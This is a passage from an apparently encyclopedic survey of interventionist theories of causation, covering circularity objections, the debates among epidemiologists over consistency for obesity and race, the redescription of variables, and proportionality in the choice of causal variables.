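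This interpretation can also favor a model that reverses cause and effect. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, every available action that sets the effect also changes the cause, exactly as the reversed model predicts. It is as if everyone who moved a barometer's needle also changed the air pressure to match. So the reversed model is valid under these actions, while the correct model is not.

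The remaining option is to count as interventions only the simplest actions that would set a variable to a given value. Suppose someone wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect her heart. A study in which the participants also took up vigorous exercise would not answer her question. It seems natural not to count smoking plus exercise as an intervention on smoking, because there are simpler ways to take up smoking. This option gives up conditions 1 and 2, and it requires a measure of how complex an action is. If we derived that measure from the causal model, by counting the variables that the action changes, our reasoning would be circular again.

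How we measure the simplicity of an action can determine whether a model is valid. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a person who can go to any of six positions, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. The odd positions carry a reward and the even ones a penalty. Someone who usually picks a position at random gets a reward on two thirds of visits to the left, so a model in which the side causes the outcome predicts a reward with probability 2/3 after an intervention that sets the side to "left". If the simplest action is the least specific one, the person chooses among the three left positions at random, and the model is right. If the simplest action is the one that takes the fewest steps, the person goes to position 2, which is the closest, and always gets the penalty, so the model is wrong.

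"Left" is a macro-value with three realizations that have different effects, so it fails the requirement of a single effect. The model is valid under the first measure of simplicity only because that measure excludes the actions that would reveal these differences. Counting only the simplest actions is therefore a poor way to test whether going left has a single effect, though it may be a sensible way to predict what will happen when people go left in the usual way.

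In established sciences, experimental protocols and conventions usually settle which actions count as interventions on a variable. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. For example, researchers could try to make a language model more honest through several training procedures, but they have no shared sense of whether these are all the same intervention.

### Is Woodward's definition circular?

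Jørgensen and colleagues make precise an old worry that interventionism is circular, because Woodward defines a cause by what interventions would do, and an intervention by its causes and effects. Woodward answered this worry in 2003 by arguing that the circularity is harmless. To establish that a coin toss is an intervention on who takes a drug, we need to know what else the toss affects and what it is correlated with, but not whether the drug causes recovery. His encyclopedia entry adds that people do learn about causes from experiments, which would be hard to explain if they had to know the answer beforehand.

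This is a good reply to the kind of circularity in Sofia's reasoning. Pearl's definition is more vulnerable to it, because he requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism as it was, including any mechanism that connects X to Y. To decide whether an action meets that requirement, we must already know how X affects Y. Woodward's conditions don't mention the relationship between X and Y, so an experimenter who follows them can decide that the coin toss qualifies as an intervention before anyone recovers, and disappointing results give her no grounds to change her mind.

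Baumgartner and Drouet raise a different objection, about how we could justify calling something an intervention. To know that the coin toss is an intervention on treatment, we have to know that it causes treatment. By Woodward's definition, this means some intervention on the toss would change who gets treated. To know that this second intervention really is one, we have to know that it causes the result of the toss, which takes a third intervention, and so on without end. Checking that the toss affects recovery only through treatment starts another regress, because we would have to hold treatment fixed by another intervention.

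Definitions don't usually cause this trouble. To find out whether a ring is gold, we can do a chemical test and stop when we reach something we are willing to take for granted. We can even go by the price, because a chemical test could confirm that expensive rings tend to be gold. Baumgartner and Drouet argue that neither method works for causes and interventions, because their definitions only lead back to each other. Yet everyone agrees that a coin toss is a suitable intervention in a drug trial. Baumgartner and Drouet conclude that this knowledge must rest on some other understanding of causation, such as one based on probabilities.

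They then show that standard methods for inferring causes from observational data can't easily fill the gap. These methods can sometimes establish that I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y, but then the same data already settle whether X causes Y, so there is no need to carry out the intervention. This is because, given the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, if I causes X and has no connection with Y except through X, then I and Y are correlated exactly when X causes Y.

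The regress seems to be a problem for anyone who wants Woodward's definition to be the only source of causal knowledge. Few experimenters want this, and they can rely on what they already know about coins. In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) similarly argues that Woodward's theory is viciously circular as a definition of causation, but that part of it states a true sufficient condition for causation and can support sound inferences from experiments. He would keep this part as a theory of intervention.

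Even so, Woodward's conditions need care when applied to a macro-variable. An intervention on total cholesterol must affect heart disease only through total cholesterol. If a drug that raises LDL failed this condition because it acts through LDL, there would be no interventions on total cholesterol at all, since total cholesterol can't change unless HDL or LDL does. Woodward's 2015 exception for supervenience offers a solution: a change in LDL counts as part of the change in total cholesterol, rather than as a separate route to heart disease. Both the HDL drug and the LDL drug then count as interventions on total cholesterol, provided they have no relevant side effects. Their different results show that medium total cholesterol doesn't have a single effect.

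### Taking elementary actions as basic

*Phenomenological Causality* proposes starting with a set of elementary actions and using them to define the causal graph, rather than using the graph to decide which actions are interventions on a single variable.

The proposal starts from the example of a box with several dials on the front and a knob for each. If the dials show voltages, we may be able to open the box and follow the wires to see whether a knob acts on just one voltage. If we can't open it, we can only turn a knob and see which dials move. To say which of these changes are direct, we need to know how the voltages affect one another, which is what we wanted to find out. Many questions in economics are like this. Many policies would raise a country's gross national product, but we can't trace wires to see which of them act on it directly.

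Whether today's temperature affects tomorrow's, for example, depends on what "temperature" means. The temperature of the air right next to the sensor has a negligible effect, while the average temperature of the whole region has a large one. The two are nearly always the same when nobody interferes, but they differ as soon as someone heats the air around the sensor.

One could avoid the problem by studying only the effects of the knobs, just as a doctor could ask what each drug does without mentioning cholesterol. *Phenomenological Causality* criticizes this solution because it gives up on understanding what happens inside the box. In Jørgensen and colleagues' restatement of the proposed definition, a causal graph is valid relative to a set of actions if the observational data satisfy the causal Markov condition, each action changes how exactly one variable depends on its direct causes, and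 every variable has at least one such action.

Jørgensen and colleagues object that the last requirement is too strict. Suppose age affects both who takes a drug and who recovers. Nobody can change a patient's age, and there may be no way to change how recovery depends on age and the drug. The graph would then be invalid under this requirement, even though it could still correctly predict what happens when doctors change who takes the drug. They also point out that we can't always tell whether an action has changed how a variable depends on its causes. For example, the first trial of a drug can't show whether the recovery rate among people who take it has changed, because nobody has taken it before.

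The proposal also does not specify which actions are elementary. In the cholesterol example, if the only elementary action on total cholesterol is to raise LDL and HDL equally, an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease correctly represents its effects. If raising LDL alone is also elementary, the arrow is incorrect, because that action changes which heart disease score goes with a given total. An experimenter can test total cholesterol against any list of actions, but she has to choose the list before seeing the results.

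## How do epidemiologists treat obesity, race and other variables that can be changed in many ways?

Epidemiologists usually define an intervention in writing beforehand. The protocol for a trial of heart transplants, for example, specifies the surgical technique, the anesthesia and the drugs patients take afterwards. Interventions on a variable like obesity are harder to define, because nobody can assign obesity directly and people can become obese, or stop being obese, in many ways. Epidemiologists, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether such variables have definite effects.

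### Potential outcomes and consistency

Most of the debate uses the notation of potential outcomes. Let A be 1 if a patient gets a transplant and 0 if she gets only drugs, and let Y be 1 if she dies within five years and 0 otherwise. Y(1) is the outcome she would have with a transplant, and Y(0) is the outcome with only drugs. The average effect of a transplant is P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so researchers need assumptions to connect potential outcomes with data.

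Consistency is the assumption that a patient who has A = a shows the outcome Y(a), however A came to be a. In a randomized trial, it justifies the second of these two steps:

P(Y(a) = 1) = P(Y(a) = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a).

The first step holds because randomization makes the treated patients representative of everyone in the trial. The second step replaces the treated patients' potential outcomes with their actual outcomes.

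Miguel Hernán and James Robins explain in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) that consistency is difficult when a treatment can have several versions, though it seems too obvious to need stating. Consistency means, for example, that if someone takes aspirin and dies, death is that person's outcome under aspirin. They describe two trials with identical populations and the same protocol, which has no rule for matching patients with surgeons. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, while in the other, patients get a surgeon regardless of their risk.

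Suppose half the patients are high-risk, and 40% of them die with an inexperienced surgeon but only 5% with an experienced one. Of the low-risk patients, 1% die with either. If half the surgeons are experienced, 3% of transplant patients die in the first trial and about 12% in the second. Both trials used randomization, so confounding can't explain the difference. Heart transplants therefore have no single death rate in this population unless we specify who operates.

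We can write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome under version k of treatment a. If Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every pair of versions, we can leave out the version and write Y(a). Epidemiologists call this condition treatment-variation irrelevance. It applies the requirement that each value have one effect to individual patients instead of to probabilities. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) distinguishes it from consistency in the narrow sense, which links potential outcomes to observed ones. The paper suggests that researchers comparing several studies can treat consistency as equality between distributions of outcomes, which is less demanding than equality for every patient.

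Versions of a treatment may differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a study of exercise needn't specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park. But Hernán and Robins accept that no test can establish that the remaining vagueness is harmless. Experts have to agree that it is, and they may later change their minds, for instance if leaning to the right while running turned out to be harmful.

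### Obesity and water

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. The studies compare people with different values of body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) without saying how a person would move from one value to another. Diet, exercise and surgery could all bring the same person to a BMI of 20, yet lead to different risks of death. On this view, "the effect of obesity on mortality" is undefined until researchers specify the intervention. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (2024) adds depression, cancer and amputation to the list of ways to lose weight.

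Hernán and Robins see the appeal of knowing that many people would live longer if they somehow lost weight, but they raise two problems with leaving the method unspecified. The first is that an unspecified intervention may be absurd. A study that compares obese with non-obese 40-year-olds corresponds to a trial that instantly gives obese people a BMI of 25, perhaps by "massive liposuction". They would rather imagine a trial in which people lose 5% of their BMI each year for as long as it is above 25. Someone who started at 35 would need seven years. This trial still doesn't specify how people lose the weight, but its pace is realistic.

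The other problem is that researchers can't know what to adjust for, because the possible confounders depend on the intervention. The factors that lead people to exercise, for example, are different from those that lead them to eat less. If nobody can specify an intervention, Hernán and Robins would treat obesity as a predictor of death and leave open whether it is a cause. A variable can predict an outcome without causing it, as carrying a lighter predicts lung cancer.

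Epidemiologists allow that obesity can have a well-defined effect on some outcomes. For example, if employers who see applicants' photographs call fewer obese applicants to interview, the effect depends on how obese the applicants look. It may not matter whether they gained the weight by overeating or by giving up exercise.

In 2016, Hernán made the general point by asking whether water kills. A swig of fresh water is usually harmless, but one from London's Broad Street pump during the 1854 cholera outbreak could be fatal. He advises adding details until no meaningful vagueness remains. This works, but so does finding a better variable. Once we know whether water contains cholera bacteria, we don't need to know which pump it came from. The example therefore gives some support to people who want to describe causes as states of the world instead of as things people do.

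### Does the demand exclude real causes?

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, object that epidemiologists who insist on well-defined interventions end up studying only what people can manipulate. Moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, heat waves cause deaths, and mutations cause drug resistance. In each case the alternative is clear, though nobody can bring it about. What people can manipulate also changes over time. Doctors regarded high cholesterol as a cause of cardiovascular disease long before they had statins to lower it. Requiring well-defined interventions also has little to do with how epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer. They combined clinical, pathological and many other kinds of evidence.

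Defenders reply that they never required feasibility. In *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016) say that an intervention should ideally be specific enough, and needs to be feasible only when the aim is to guide an imminent policy decision. Hernán and Robins agree in their textbook, and point out that scientists considered the effects of gene variants well enough defined before anyone could edit genes. In their *Authors' Reply* (2016), Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce concede that the approach doesn't logically require feasibility. But they complain that its teachers mostly choose feasible examples, and that nobody has made clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

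The complaint about feasibility seems to concern a field's habits more than its principles. Vandenbroucke and colleagues' second objection is more fundamental, because it applies to any demand for a specific intervention, feasible or not. They argue that if states such as obesity and high blood pressure couldn't be causes, epidemiologists could study only interventions, not the origins of disease. Epidemiologists also couldn't attribute a number of deaths to obesity without first naming a way to prevent obesity.

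### Specifying the state instead of the means

Tyler VanderWeele (2018) proposed a definition under which many states would count as well-defined interventions, even if no one specifies how they came about. In the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, he defines a hypothetical intervention as the specification of a state, X = x, which may be contrary to fact. It is well defined for an outcome Y if, for each person in the population, that state, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, fixes a unique value of Y (or a unique probability distribution for Y).

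A gene variant can pass this test, because we can easily imagine it being different while everything else stays the same. This is harder to imagine for a town's temperature. For it to be 30 degrees instead of 40, the wind, the air pressure and the weather in neighboring towns might have to be different too, and they could differ in many ways. Human actions are often easier to imagine changing on their own, which may explain why epidemiologists like them as examples. But actions can be ambiguous too. "Take the pill" doesn't specify morning or evening, and the time might matter for some patients.

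Whether an intervention is well defined also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. Suppose a pill lowers someone's systolic blood pressure to 121 if she takes it in the morning and to 126 if she takes it in the evening. Unless we specify the time, the pill's effect on her exact blood pressure is ambiguous, but its effect on whether she is below 130 is well defined, because she is below 130 either way.

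Judea Pearl argues that the effect of obesity needs no such repair. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), he takes the effect to be P(mortality | do(obesity = x)), defined by a minimal, hypothetical change to obesity alone. He imagines Lady Nature increasing the fat content of a certain muscle by 1% and leaving everything else as it was. He accepts that diet and exercise have different side effects, which researchers have to deal with when they estimate the effect of obesity from real interventions.

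Pearl gives several examples of scientists talking this way. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet we say that tire pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Doctors measure blood pressure because they think it affects the body, although different ways of lowering it have different side effects. Researchers may also want to know the effect of smoking on cancer even if they can vary only cigarette advertising. Knowing this effect would let them predict the results of many anti-smoking policies, even in places where people respond to advertising differently.

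He adds that consistency is a theorem, not an assumption. In a causal model of equations, setting X to the value it already has for a particular person changes nothing for her, so Y(x) = Y. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the model contains the right variables. The theorem also holds in a model where total cholesterol determines heart disease, and such a model can make false predictions about a drug that raises HDL.

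Pearl calls BMI a coarse proxy and thinks obesity should ideally be a list of many factors. He also notes that a partly specified instruction, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of results. "Set BMI to 30" looks like such an instruction, since muscle and fat can both produce that value. So he is defending the effect of a more detailed variable than the one Hernán and Taubman criticized. VanderWeele thinks his proposal roughly matches Pearl's do-operator, as long as the state is specific enough to fix the outcome.

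Pearl and VanderWeele still disagree about temperature. Pearl would hold the wind and air pressure at their current values and change only the temperature. VanderWeele worries that it may be unclear what else has to change when the temperature does. Pearl's method gives a definite answer if the model describes what would happen under that combination of wind, pressure and temperature. This is easier to believe of a model of gas in a cylinder than of a model of a town's weather.

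### Race and sex

The statistician Paul Holland held a stricter view than any of these, which he summed up in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation". He counted as causes only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment, and concluded that race is not a cause. As Dong explains the distinction, a treatment such as a drug or a diet exists independently of the person who receives it, while an attribute such as being a woman or being Black is part of who the person is, and nobody can change it without changing other characteristics.

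Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour took the opposite side in a 2014 commentary whose title includes *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Dong counts them among a growing number of researchers who want to allow more kinds of intervention, and so more kinds of cause. One argument on this side is that sex makes a difference to other things whether or not anyone can change it. Pearl calls sex a cause because variables such as hormone levels and height respond to it. Vandenbroucke and colleagues say that being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries, and that the alternative, being born with an X and a Y, is perfectly clear.

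Holland's rule excludes too much, because scientists routinely measure the effects of attributes such as mass, chemical composition and many physiological states. But this doesn't show that every attribute has a well-defined effect. Dong doubts that researchers could isolate the direct effect of sex on something like the choice of a college major, even if that effect is well defined. They would have to hold sex biases fixed, and all their data come from a society in which those biases are always present. The total effect, which includes the influence of the biases, may be easier to identify.

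Race is more difficult because people disagree about what it is. If race is biological, an intervention on it would change genes, but there is probably no set of gene variants that identifies a race, and changing different genes could have different effects. If race includes a cultural upbringing, the intervention must change that too. If it is ancestry, changing a person's race means changing their ancestors' race. More genetic or sociological data wouldn't necessarily settle which of these interventions is right.

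The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi argues that race can nonetheless be a cause. He imagines a society with two racial groups that are alike in education, work experience and every other possible cause of wages. If one group gets far fewer well-paid jobs, race is the only possible cause. Dong replies that race in this imagined society may not be the variable we care about, because real racial groups differ in many ways, which is partly why race is so hard to define. Marcellesi also suggests assigning race to embryos at random, by editing their genes and swapping them between mothers. Dong objects that the treatments would then be gene editing and an upbringing, not race itself.

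Dong advises against treating race as a cause unless someone can remove the ambiguity. For some questions this is fairly easy, as it is with obesity and job interviews. An experimenter can vary the name or photograph on otherwise identical job applications to measure the effect of the race an employer perceives. This experiment wouldn't show how race affects lifetime earnings, because that effect also depends on things like schools and neighborhoods.

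### Keeping, splitting or dropping a variable

Dong offers a general account of what makes an intervention well defined. An intervention on X is well defined for a study of Y if it meets two conditions:

1. X has a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions, which need only be conceivable.
2. Researchers can identify that effect from the intervention they actually have, directly or by some indirect method.

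The second condition doesn't require the actual intervention to be ideal. An instrument that influences X without overriding X's usual causes can be good enough. Dong regards this as a rough characterization, not a rigorous definition, because what counts as "sufficiently" definite depends on the study. It is mainly useful for separating kinds of ambiguity that call for different responses.

| Source of the ambiguity | Example | What to do |
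|---|---|---|
| The variable combines components with different effects | Total cholesterol and heart disease | Split it if the difference is too large to tolerate |
| The effect depends on circumstances | Biodiversity and the stability of an ecosystem | Keep it, and compare similar cases |
| People disagree about what the variable is | Race | Drop it by default, or replace it |
| The available interventions have side effects | Obesity and mortality | Keep it if researchers can correct for the side effects |

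Changing total cholesterol while holding LDL fixed amounts to intervening on HDL, so removing the ambiguity this way already means splitting the variable. But splitting has drawbacks, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases.

Biodiversity is a difficult variable because its effect on a habitat's stability depends on how the species there interact. Two equally diverse habitats can therefore differ in stability, though biodiversity may still have a definite effect among habitats with similar interactions. The effects of almost every variable in medicine or social science depend on circumstances in this way, so giving up all such variables would leave very little to study.

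Dong mainly criticizes Hernán and Taubman for not distinguishing an ambiguous effect from an intervention with side effects. Suppose exercise and diet reduce people's BMI equally, but exercise lowers their risk of death by 5 percentage points and diet by 3. Suppose we also know, from people who exercised without losing weight, that exercise lowers the risk by 2 points on its own. If diet has no such separate effect and the effects add up, the weight loss accounts for 3 points in both cases. The different results would then be no reason to stop treating obesity as a cause.

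Whether losing weight has the same effect however people do it depends on physiology, particularly on how excess fat tissue causes disease, and Hernán and Taubman's argument doesn't settle it. In practice, researchers may be unable to measure the side effects well enough, in which case Dong would agree that the available interventions on obesity are ill defined. Even so, someone predicting a country's death rate over several decades might do better with a few variables such as obesity and high blood pressure than with a long list of habits.

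This problem is common in recent applied work. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* (2026) warns that even unbiased estimates are hard to interpret when they average over different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* (2025) says that socioeconomic status fails the consistency assumption because it has so many parts. But researchers who study inequality often don't intend to change socioeconomic status directly. They can use it to describe who is worse off, and ask how much a policy would narrow the gap between rich and poor children by changing a factor that lies between socioeconomic status and the outcome.

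*Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) argues that perhaps no variable in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense. It recommends that researchers say which kinds of income and income change their estimate combines, and how the effects of these are likely to differ.

### When nobody recorded the versions

Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, present a method for cases where the versions of a treatment are hidden. They illustrate it with invented data on golfers playing a short hole. Players who use a putter for their second shot finish in two strokes 10% of the time, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. This could be because better golfers putt more often, or because golfers usually putt when their first shot has landed on the green. Knaeble and colleagues treat the position of the ball as a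 version of the treatment, since putting from the green is very different from putting out of long grass. One could equally call it a confounder, because it affects both the choice of club and the score.

The method deals with the two explanations separately. Let ψ be the average difference in a golfer's chance of success between when she naturally ends up putting and when she naturally ends up using an iron, and let τ be the same difference if someone forced the choice of club. The bias from versions is K = ψ − τ. If the data and some assumptions about the golfers imply that ψ lies between L and U, then τ lies between L − K and U − K.

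In the example, Knaeble and colleagues assume that differences between golfers account for half the variation in the choice of club and half the variation in success. It follows that ψ is between 0.05 and 0.43, so differences in skill can't explain the whole association. To be sure that putting itself helps, we would also need to know that K is less than 0.05. The data don't contain that information, so it has to come from knowledge of golf.

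In a large randomized trial, L and U are equal, and uncertainty about differences between people disappears. But K may still be nonzero, for example if patients know which treatment they are getting.

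## Do the criteria single out one correct set of variables?

Woodward's criteria exclude many bad variables, but they may leave more than one good set. We can translate any set of variables into others that carry the same information, and we can describe any cause in more or less detail. Some philosophers have concluded from this that the criteria don't determine which variables are right.

### Two particles, described in two ways

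Suppose each member of a population is a pair of particles on a line. Their positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The particles stay where they are unless someone moves them, and moving one has no effect on the other. A causal graph of the two positions therefore has no arrow between them. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, replaces the positions with two other variables:

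C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

C and D carry the same information as the positions P₁ and P₂, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3.

Changing C while leaving D alone has no later effect on D, and vice versa, so the new graph has no arrow either. But C and D are strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, because each has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. They have no common cause. The particles' positions can't be one, because C and D just redescribe those positions at the same moment. C and D therefore violate the causal Markov condition, although the positions satisfy it.

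What counts as changing only one variable also depends on the description:

| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| After moving only the first particle | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After changing only C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both C and D, while changing C alone means moving both particles.

C and D can take any combination of values, unlike the hours of the four daily activities, which are tied together by definition. So C and D meet the requirement of independent fixability as well as the positions do. Each pair can be defined in terms of the other, so the definitional relation between the pairs gives no reason to prefer either one.

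Redescription can also make a simple causal relationship look complicated. Suppose A causes B, with B = 3A + noise. If we use 2A + B and A + 2B instead, each new variable depends on the other once the system has settled, and their noise terms are correlated. When Spirtes wrote, nobody had a reliable method for inferring graphs with both features.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear models and finds that the problem is quite general. Let x be a list of variables, W the matrix of their effects on one another, and e the noise, so that x = Wx + e. Any invertible matrix T gives new variables y = Tx, which obey

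y = (TWT⁻¹)y + Te.

This equation has the same form as the original. The matrix TWT⁻¹ also has the same eigenvalues as W, and these determine whether the system settles into an equilibrium. So we can't reject the translated model on the ground that it never settles.

"Grue" comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed in 1955. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence thus seems to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. "Grue" looks artificial to us because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, and otherwise green) would need the date to define "green",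 as grue if examined before it and otherwise bleen. In the same way, P₁ looks like a mixture to someone who starts with C and D.

*The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) replaces "blue" with "fast" to show how odd the grue prediction is. Nobody expects emeralds to turn from green to fast, because we know of nothing that could cause that change. Leaves do turn from green to red in autumn, so a grue-like prediction about them succeeds. This is a sensible answer about emeralds, but it relies on causal knowledge, so it doesn't help someone who has to choose variables before learning what causes what.

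### What could break the tie?

Eberhardt considers how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help us choose between sets of variables. In the particle example, the possibility of intervening seems to favor the positions, because we can push one particle and leave the other alone, while changing C alone requires coordinating the movement of two particles in different places. Spirtes accepts that no mechanism could reliably do this in an instant, since it would need a signal faster than light.

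But he doubts that this settles the matter for most sciences. Predictions about a change in C hold even if the change is accidental. Many variables also have no separate locations, such as inflation and gross domestic product, which are both properties of the whole economy. And people who pass a law or prescribe a drug often don't know which variable they are changing. One drug might change only LDL, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between HDL and LDL unchanged. The possibility of intervening therefore singles out one set of variables only if we already know which actions change one thing at a time.

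Statistical independence also favors the positions over C and D, but not over every alternative. The sum and difference of the positions, P₁ + P₂ and P₁ − P₂, have a covariance of 1 − 1 = 0. Since the positions are independent and normally distributed, the sum and difference are also independent. Spirtes notes that linear systems with normal distributions always have infinitely many such sets of independent variables. Other distributions narrow the choice. If separate coin tosses put each particle at 1 or −1, the sum and difference would not be independent, because a sum of 2 would require a difference of 0.

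Simplicity also counts against C and D, whose graph needs an extra link to represent their correlation. But a preference for simplicity can also favor variables that leave out causal relations we need. For A and B, where B = 3A + noise, we could replace B with B − 3A. The new variable is the noise, which is independent of A, so the graph has no arrows. If A is a student's hours of study and B is her exam score, B − 3A is how far she scores above or below what her hours predict. A teacher who wants to raise scores still needs B and the arrow from A to B. In any linear system without loops, we could repeat this kind of replacement until no arrows were left.

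This argument doesn't make causal claims arbitrary. Someone who uses C and D will predict the same results for any movement of the particles as someone who uses their positions, provided the movement is translated correctly. The two sets of variables for Hall's railway did give opposite answers, but they weren't translations of each other.

Conflicts can arise, however, if a researcher records only part of a description. Spirtes gives an example with two independent two-valued variables, which we can picture as two coins. Let Match record whether the coins show the same side. Changing Match alone means turning over the second coin if we describe the coins by Match and the first coin, but turning over the first if we describe them by Match and the second. A researcher who records only Match has no reason to prefer either meaning of "changing Match alone".

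Now suppose a bell rings whenever the first coin shows heads. Match affects the bell if we hold the second coin fixed, but not if we hold the first one fixed. The requirement that each value of a variable have one effect resolves this conflict. Match is a bad variable for explaining the bell because "not matching" covers both heads–tails, when the bell rings, and tails–heads, when it doesn't. Spirtes's examples therefore count against the idea that only one set of variables is correct, but they don't show that no set is correct or that all sets are equally good.

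### How much detail should a cause include?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Most people would rather say that it pecked because the chip was red than because it was scarlet, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Yablo's principle of proportionality holds that a cause should include just the detail that matters to its effect. In Woodward's 2010 version, a good causal claim gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would be different, and no other information.

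Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this principle doesn't favor "red", and that attempts to strengthen it favor descriptions that are nearly empty. She compares variables like these, each of which has two values:

| Variable | Pigeon pecks | Pigeon doesn't peck |
|---|---|---|
| Two shades | Scarlet | Cyan |
| Red | Any shade of red | Any other color |
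| List | Red, food, tickling or electrical stimulation of the brain | None of these |
| Whole circumstances | Any complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck | Any other circumstances |

The two-shades variable and the red variable each have values that correspond one to one with pecking and not pecking, so Woodward's principle gives no reason to prefer the red variable.

We could also require a variable to cover every way the effect might come about. Red then does better than the two shades, because it covers crimson and purple, but the list does better still. But scientists don't explain things with such lists. Ecologists might say that rabbits became scarce because there were more foxes, but they wouldn't add "or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza".

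Franklin-Hall then considers whether stability could favor red over the list. Red makes the pigeon peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from its eyes are intact. The list depends on these conditions and others, since food and tickling work through different pathways. But if we write all the conditions in, we get the variable for whole circumstances, and no change in the background can disrupt its relationship with pecking. That variable is almost useless, because we learn from it only that the pigeon was in circumstances in which it would peck. Franklin-Hall compares this to the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormitive virtue".

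She thinks the trouble arises because interventionists let almost anything with two values count as a variable. They could restrict variables to natural properties, but she suspects that philosophers would just copy the list of natural properties from the sciences. They could also adopt the philosopher John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can already control.

### Replies to Franklin-Hall

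McDonald replies that the two-shades variable isn't exhaustive, except in the two-color factory. The rule that a variable's values must be mutually exclusive would also prevent colors and tickling from being values of the same variable, since the pigeon can see red and feel tickling at the same time.

On this view, the right cause depends on which possibilities we treat as relevant. For example, drinking hemlock is a proportional cause of Socrates's death if the only relevant alternative is not drinking it. If eating the leaves is also a relevant alternative, the proportional cause is consuming hemlock in any form. McDonald thinks listeners fill in the relevant alternatives much as they do in ordinary conversation.

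Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from the interventionist view that explanations should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. If we know that the pigeon pecked because the chip was red and not some other color, we can infer that it wouldn't have pecked at a cyan one. So an explanation in terms of red includes all the information in an explanation that contrasts only two shades, and more.

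The list omits some information that the explanation in terms of red includes. It implies that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked if someone had made sure that it saw no red, got no food and felt no tickling or electrical stimulation. But it leaves open that the pigeon pecked because someone tickled it. It therefore doesn't imply that changing the color alone would have stopped the pecking, and it suggests that preventing tickling might have, even though nobody was tickling the pigeon.

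Blanchard concludes that covering more possibilities makes an explanation better only if the possibilities exclude one another, as colors do. He adds a principle favoring explanations that leave out idle causes such as tickling. His argument concerns explanations of single events, and he thinks the whole list may be a perfectly good answer to the question of why pigeons peck in general.

This seems to answer the charge that interventionism favors nearly empty explanations. The same reasoning applies to the variable for whole circumstances, which doesn't identify the color as what to change. But the reply still allows more than one level of detail. As Blanchard notes, Woodward no longer has a deep reason to prefer the red variable to one with a separate value for every shade, because he has dropped his rule against distinctions that make no difference to the effect. Blanchard isn't sure that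 Woodward should have dropped it. The red variable and the shade variable both give correct predictions about the pigeon, and someone who wants to match the paint on the chip needs to know the shade.

Blanchard's argument also starts with color, tickling and feeding as separate variables, which the redescription challenge calls into question. Someone could leave out feeding and electrical stimulation and start with two variables: whether anyone tickles the pigeon, and whether exactly one of red and tickling is present. These carry the same information as color and tickling. But in these terms, "red" means either that exactly one is present and there is no tickling, or that both are present, so "red" is now the variable that looks like an artificial list. Someone who starts with these variables and someone who starts with color and tickling would still agree about which physical changes would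 have stopped the pigeon from pecking.

### Variables defined by an "or"

The list in the pigeon example is unhelpful but doesn't threaten the definition of a cause. *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* (Hoffmann-Kolss 2023) shows that other disjunctive variables, which have a value defined by an "or", do threaten it.

Suppose an experimenter plans to give a woman a painkiller to test whether her headaches cause her allergic rash. The woman is allergic to apples. Let Z be 1 if she eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise. If she has taken the painkiller and eaten no apples, giving her an apple changes Z from 0 to 1 and brings on a rash, so Z passes Woodward's test for being a cause of the rash.

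But an intervention on her headache must be independent of any cause of the rash that bypasses the headache. Z is partly defined in terms of the painkiller, so the two are correlated, and giving the painkiller is therefore not an intervention on the headache. We can construct a variable like Z for any proposed intervention, as long as the effect has some other cause. No intervention on the headache would then be possible, so the headache couldn't be a cause of the rash, whatever the facts about her body.

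Ignoring correlations that hold by definition would lead to a different problem. Woodward's test for a direct cause requires us to hold other variables fixed. Suppose the woman has a headache but no rash, and has had neither a painkiller nor an apple, so Z is 1. To keep Z at 1 while giving her the painkiller, we have to feed her an apple, and she gets a rash. Her headache then counts as a cause of the rash even if the two have nothing to do with each other.

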